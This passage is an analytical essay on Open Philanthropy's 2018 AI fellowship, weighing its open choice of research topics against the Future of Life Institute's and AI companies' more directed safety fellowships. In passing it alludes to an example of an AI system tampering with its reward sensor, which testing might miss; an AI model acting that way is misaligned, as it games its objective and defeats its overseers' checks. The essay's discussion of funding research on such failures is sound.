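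Open Philanthropy funded the two separate scholarships of 2018 explicitly to help grow technical AI safety, so it probably left fellows free to choose their research on purpose. It didn't explain this choice in the announcement, and one has to infer its reasons partly from what it wrote about the field in general.

### The community

Open Philanthropy wanted fellows to use its gatherings, once or twice a year, to get to know each other, discuss their work and meet other researchers with similar interests. It hoped for a culture of "trust, debate, excitement, and intellectual excellence".

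The first seven fellows studied at six universities in three countries, so most of them would rarely have met otherwise.

The community may also have partly substituted for control over topics, since Open Philanthropy could still influence a fellow's research through conversation after making an award. A student who knew little about alignment could hear why other people worked on it, and might change direction. One or two meetings a year probably wouldn't do this often. An adviser sees a student far more frequently, and the adviser's opinion of a topic can affect the student's papers, recommendations and job prospects.

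Still, the community remained a large part of the offer. Open Philanthropy opened its 2021 call by describing the program as support for "a community" of students.

### What the first seven fellows worked on

The subjects in this table come from the biographies Open Philanthropy published in 2018. The last column is a judgment about how directly each subject related to AI safety, and someone with another view of alignment might classify several of the fellows differently.

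| Fellow | Subject when chosen | Relation to safety |
|---|---|---|
| Aditi Raghunathan | Provably reliable and fair machine learning | Direct |
| Felix Berkenkamp | Robots that learn safely in uncertain environments | Direct |
| Ruth Fong | Understanding and explaining neural networks | Direct |
| Jon Gauthier | How people acquire and understand language | Indirect |
| Noam Brown | Strategic reasoning with hidden information | Indirect |
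| Chris Maddison | Tools for inference and optimization | Slight |
| Michael Janner | Flexible, compositional problem solving | Slight |

Raghunathan was especially interested in systems that face adversaries, people who deliberately choose inputs to make a system fail. A test covers only the inputs someone has tried, while a proof can cover every input within a defined range. This matters for alignment because testing might miss the most dangerous behavior, as in Karnofsky's example of the tampered reward sensor.

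Berkenkamp worked on reinforcement learning for robots. A system that learns by trial and error can crash repeatedly in a video game without harm, but crashes can damage a real robot. He wanted algorithms that would keep a robot within its physical limits and come with theoretical safety guarantees. Such guarantees are clearly about safety, though they don't solve the problem of a very capable system pursuing the wrong objective.

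Fong studied the internal representations of neural networks, the patterns of activity by which a network encodes its input. If people understood these well enough, they might be able to tell in advance that a system would behave badly.

Gauthier hoped that work across AI, cognitive science and linguistics would help specify better objectives for language systems. Specifying the right objective is a central difficulty in alignment, though his interest was in language understanding. Brown used game theory to build systems that reason strategically about other players. This work could help people predict how several AI systems would interact, but it also produces programs that can bluff, because playing poker well requires it.

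Maddison wanted better tools for fitting large and flexible models to data, which could be useful in almost any kind of machine learning. Janner wanted to reproduce humans' flexible problem-solving abilities in machines. If they succeeded, the most obvious result would be more capable AI.

On this reading, three of the seven were already doing safety-related work. The fellowship could do less to change their direction, although it might have helped them do more or better work. It had the most to gain from people like Maddison and Janner, but little if they didn't change direction. Whether it was wise to leave fellows free therefore depends largely on how often good researchers in other areas move toward safety after they get funding and meet people who care about it.

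### Reasons to leave the choice to fellows

In 2018, nobody had a reliable list of the most important problems. Open Philanthropy's technical advisors disagreed with each other about parts of Percy Liang's research plans. Open Philanthropy therefore didn't have strong grounds for overruling a talented student who had thought carefully about which problems mattered most.

A list of research priorities would also have had to last for up to five years. Karnofsky's 2016 example of an alignment failure came from reinforcement learning, but most of the papers in the results section of Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships*, dated 2022 to 2025, are about language models. A student tied to the priorities of 2018 might have had to ask permission to change topics as the field changed.

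The other main argument is that a fellowship only for safety research would mostly have attracted students who already considered themselves safety researchers, and there were few of them in 2017. Leading young researchers like Brown and Maddison had plenty of other options and might not have applied if they had to give up their research topics.

Students can also easily meet a topic requirement without changing their research. Many machine learning projects make systems more reliable in some way, and a student who needs funding can describe one of them as safety research. Students have less reason to do this if the funder doesn't require a particular topic, though they could still exaggerate their interest in AI's long-term effects.

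### Would fellows have done the same work anyway?

The clearest published criticism came in May 2020, after Gertler (2020) reposted Open Philanthropy's annual review, *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*, on a discussion forum. Ryan Carey, who worked on existential risk from AI, commented that the program gave substantial weight to applicants' supervisors, universities and publications, and very little to the relevance of their research. In his own work, he had come across only a few papers by fellows from the first three rounds.

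Carey had also heard many people he considered better informed argue that excellent researchers in unrelated areas would tend to accept the money "without substantially shifting their research direction". He thought this sounded about right and said he hadn't really heard anyone argue the opposite.

The few papers Carey had seen are weak evidence because Open Philanthropy had only just chosen the 2020 class, and the 2019 class had had only about a year to produce any. The count also depends on what he considered relevant. The first class had three relevant researchers on the day it was announced if robustness and interpretability count, but possibly none if only research on systems much more capable than today's counts.

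His prediction about how people behave is more convincing. A student midway through a PhD has an adviser, a half-finished thesis and perhaps a growing reputation in one subject, and would lose some of that by changing direction. Most of the first class had already started their PhDs, and Open Philanthropy didn't require any of them to change direction.

Catherine Olsson, who investigated the 2020 class with Dewey, replied in the same thread that she had many thoughts but would rather discuss them in a call, which had not taken place by September. Her short answer was that the fellowship was "a community, not just individual scholarships handed out", and that Open Philanthropy was building it slowly over several years. Carey responded that a community's effects could still depend on how relevant its members' research was, but that he was uncertain and would be interested to see the results.

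Carey's response seems right. If the fellows mostly talked to each other about ordinary machine learning, they might enjoy it and do better research, but a program on AI risk would have little reason to pay for it. The community needed at least some members who knew about the risks and could interest the others in them. Olsson was also right that 2020 was too early to judge, but that defense is weaker now because the first class's five years of funding ended in about 2023.

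Critics could go further and argue that the fellowship did harm. If fellows mainly made AI more capable, Open Philanthropy might have helped bring transformative AI closer without making it safer. But this could be true only if the fellowship enabled capability research that would not otherwise have happened, which conflicts with the claim that the money changed nothing. If Brown and Janner would have done the same research on other funding, the only loss was the money and staff time. The fellowship may have enabled some additional capability research, but with so few students in such a large field, the effect was probably small.

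A broad mandate is also easier to defend when the same funder supports more targeted work. In September 2020, Carey noted that Open Philanthropy had introduced early-career funding for people interested in the long-term future, including AI safety. He expected this to give relevance more weight across its AI scholarships overall, which he considered an improvement.

### A similar award with a required subject

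The closest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship, which offers almost the same money as Open Philanthropy's but requires its fellows to work on "AI existential safety".

The institute's definition includes research on the most probable ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning one that permanently and drastically limits humanity's potential. It also includes technical research that could, if successful, help reduce this risk to extremely low levels.

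The institute gives examples of work that doesn't automatically qualify, and some of them are strikingly close to the subjects of the 2018 class:

- Agents that pursue objectives in partially observable environments. Poker is such an environment, because players can't see each other's cards.
- Better generative models, which learn to produce new data similar to their training data. Maddison's tools for expressive models could easily serve this purpose.
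- Preventing collisions between autonomous vehicles. Berkenkamp's work on robots that learn safely raises similar problems.

The institute counts interpretability and verification research only to the extent that it helps people analyze whether a system could cause an existential catastrophe, perhaps in situations unlike those of its training. Fong and Raghunathan would have had to show how their work did this. The institute accepts even the excluded subjects if a student has a coherent plan for using them to reduce existential risk, so any of the seven fellows might have qualified with the right proposal, though it isn't clear from their short biographies alone that any of them would have.

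So the institute's rule would have made it much harder to select this class. Whether that is an advantage depends on how likely one thinks people like Brown and Maddison were to turn to safety later.

The Future of Life Institute also deals more directly with Carey's concern about funding that changes nothing. It offers its fellowship to existing PhD students only if they would not otherwise have funding for existential-safety research. Open Philanthropy welcomed students who already had other support. A funder could adopt a condition like the institute's without restricting research topics so tightly, but it would have to rely on what applicants said about their other funding options.

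The institute even tries to influence where fellows work afterwards. They must pledge to donate half their gross pay if, within two years of finishing, they join a company that the institute considers to be racing to build artificial general intelligence and not pushing for strong, binding regulation. It names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, and the pledge applies to jobs on their safety teams too. In 2018, Open Philanthropy gave a fellowship to someone then working at DeepMind.

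Even a strict definition can lead to a wide range of results. The institute's list of papers includes studies of political bias in language models and of content moderation in different countries. These apparently come from the laboratory of Zhijing Jin, a 2022 fellow who is now an assistant professor in Toronto, so they may not have been fellowship projects. But they show how a former fellow can move beyond the original subject while also training new researchers.

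The Future of Life Institute isn't accepting applications in fall 2026. According to its *Fellowships*, it is pausing to reassess the program and has no timeline for what comes next. The institute doesn't mention any problem with the required subject, so the pause is not much evidence for or against that rule.

### Months with a mentor

More recent fellowships at AI companies give participants less time and more direction. OpenAI (2026) announced a safety fellowship that runs from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027. Fellows work with OpenAI mentors, and the company lists priority areas such as safety evaluation, robustness and the oversight of AI agents. It expects fellows to produce something substantial by the end, such as a paper, a benchmark or a dataset.

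The fellowship at Anthropic lasts four months. Mentors pitch project ideas, and fellows choose one and shape it with the mentor, usually aiming to publish.

| Program | Length | Who sets the topic | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2018 | Up to 5 years | The fellow | None specified |
| Future of Life Institute | 5 years, sometimes longer | The fellow, within existential safety | Existential-safety research |
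| OpenAI | Just under 5 months | The fellow and mentors, with priority areas from OpenAI | A paper, benchmark, dataset or similar |
| Anthropic | 4 months | The fellow, from mentors' ideas | Usually a paper or other public output |

Four months may be enough to answer a question that an experienced researcher has already identified, but not to learn a field, decide what matters in it and then do the work. An Open Philanthropy fellow could spend half a year reading and still have years left, whereas an Anthropic fellow who did the same would have used up the whole fellowship. The broad mandate therefore made more sense in a PhD program than it would in these shorter ones.

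The companies can offer things a doctoral stipend can't. Anthropic provides about $15,000 a month for computing, more than an Open Philanthropy fellow received for all research expenses in a year. It also doesn't require a PhD, published papers or previous experience in machine learning. OpenAI provides credits for using its models, but not access to its internal systems. If transformative AI is only a few years away, a program that produces results in months also has an advantage over a doctoral fellowship.

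Independence is harder to preserve in programs where fellows choose from a company's project ideas. A student with a broad mandate can conclude that the company's whole approach to safety is mistaken and spend three years developing an alternative. A fellow in the company's program can disagree too, but has much less opportunity to act on it.

### What is known about results

Anthropic reports that more than 200 people have taken part in its fellowship since early 2025. Over 65% of fellows have published work from the fellowship, and over 35% of those in past cohorts went on to work full-time on safety at the company. These figures don't establish that the program reduced risk, and some of those hired would probably have found safety jobs anyway. But they would show if the program stopped producing research or researchers.

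Open Philanthropy doesn't appear to have published similar figures for its 40 fellows, or an evaluation of the fellowship.

Open Philanthropy's annual reviews contain very little about the fellowship. Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* doesn't mention it, and its one example of an AI grant is the launch of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. The omission isn't a sign of failure, since the first class accounted for only about 1% of a year's grants and had barely started.

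Karnofsky reported that Open Philanthropy's criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare teams had written internal reviews of their grants' impact and the lessons they had learned, but he didn't mention one for AI. He planned to build up a separate impact evaluation function in 2019, and hoped to understand at least one or two groups of grants much better by 2020.

The next year's review, in the version Gertler posted, lists the second class of fellows among the year's highlights in AI. It also mentions a retreat for the fellows, so Open Philanthropy held at least one of the gatherings it had planned. The review cites the retreat as an example of an event that a larger operations team had made easier to run, but does not report what the fellows did there or whether it affected their research.

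By then, Open Philanthropy had finished one major case study of its impact and was working on several smaller ones. It kept them internal, partly because many relied on frank conversations with grantees. It may have evaluated the fellowship in the same way. Criminal justice and farm animal welfare, where results come sooner, were the areas where it felt it was learning how well its grants had worked.

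Maddison co-supervised Dami Choi, a fellow in the 2020 class. Open Philanthropy wanted this kind of connection, but two researchers in the same field could easily have met without the fellowship.

A better test would compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed selection. Both groups would have had strong records and some interest in AI's long-term effects, so if the fellows moved toward safety research much more often, the fellowship probably contributed to the difference. With 40 fellows, the test could detect only a large difference. But there would be many people to compare them with, since Open Philanthropy turned down more than 1,000 applications in the first four rounds.
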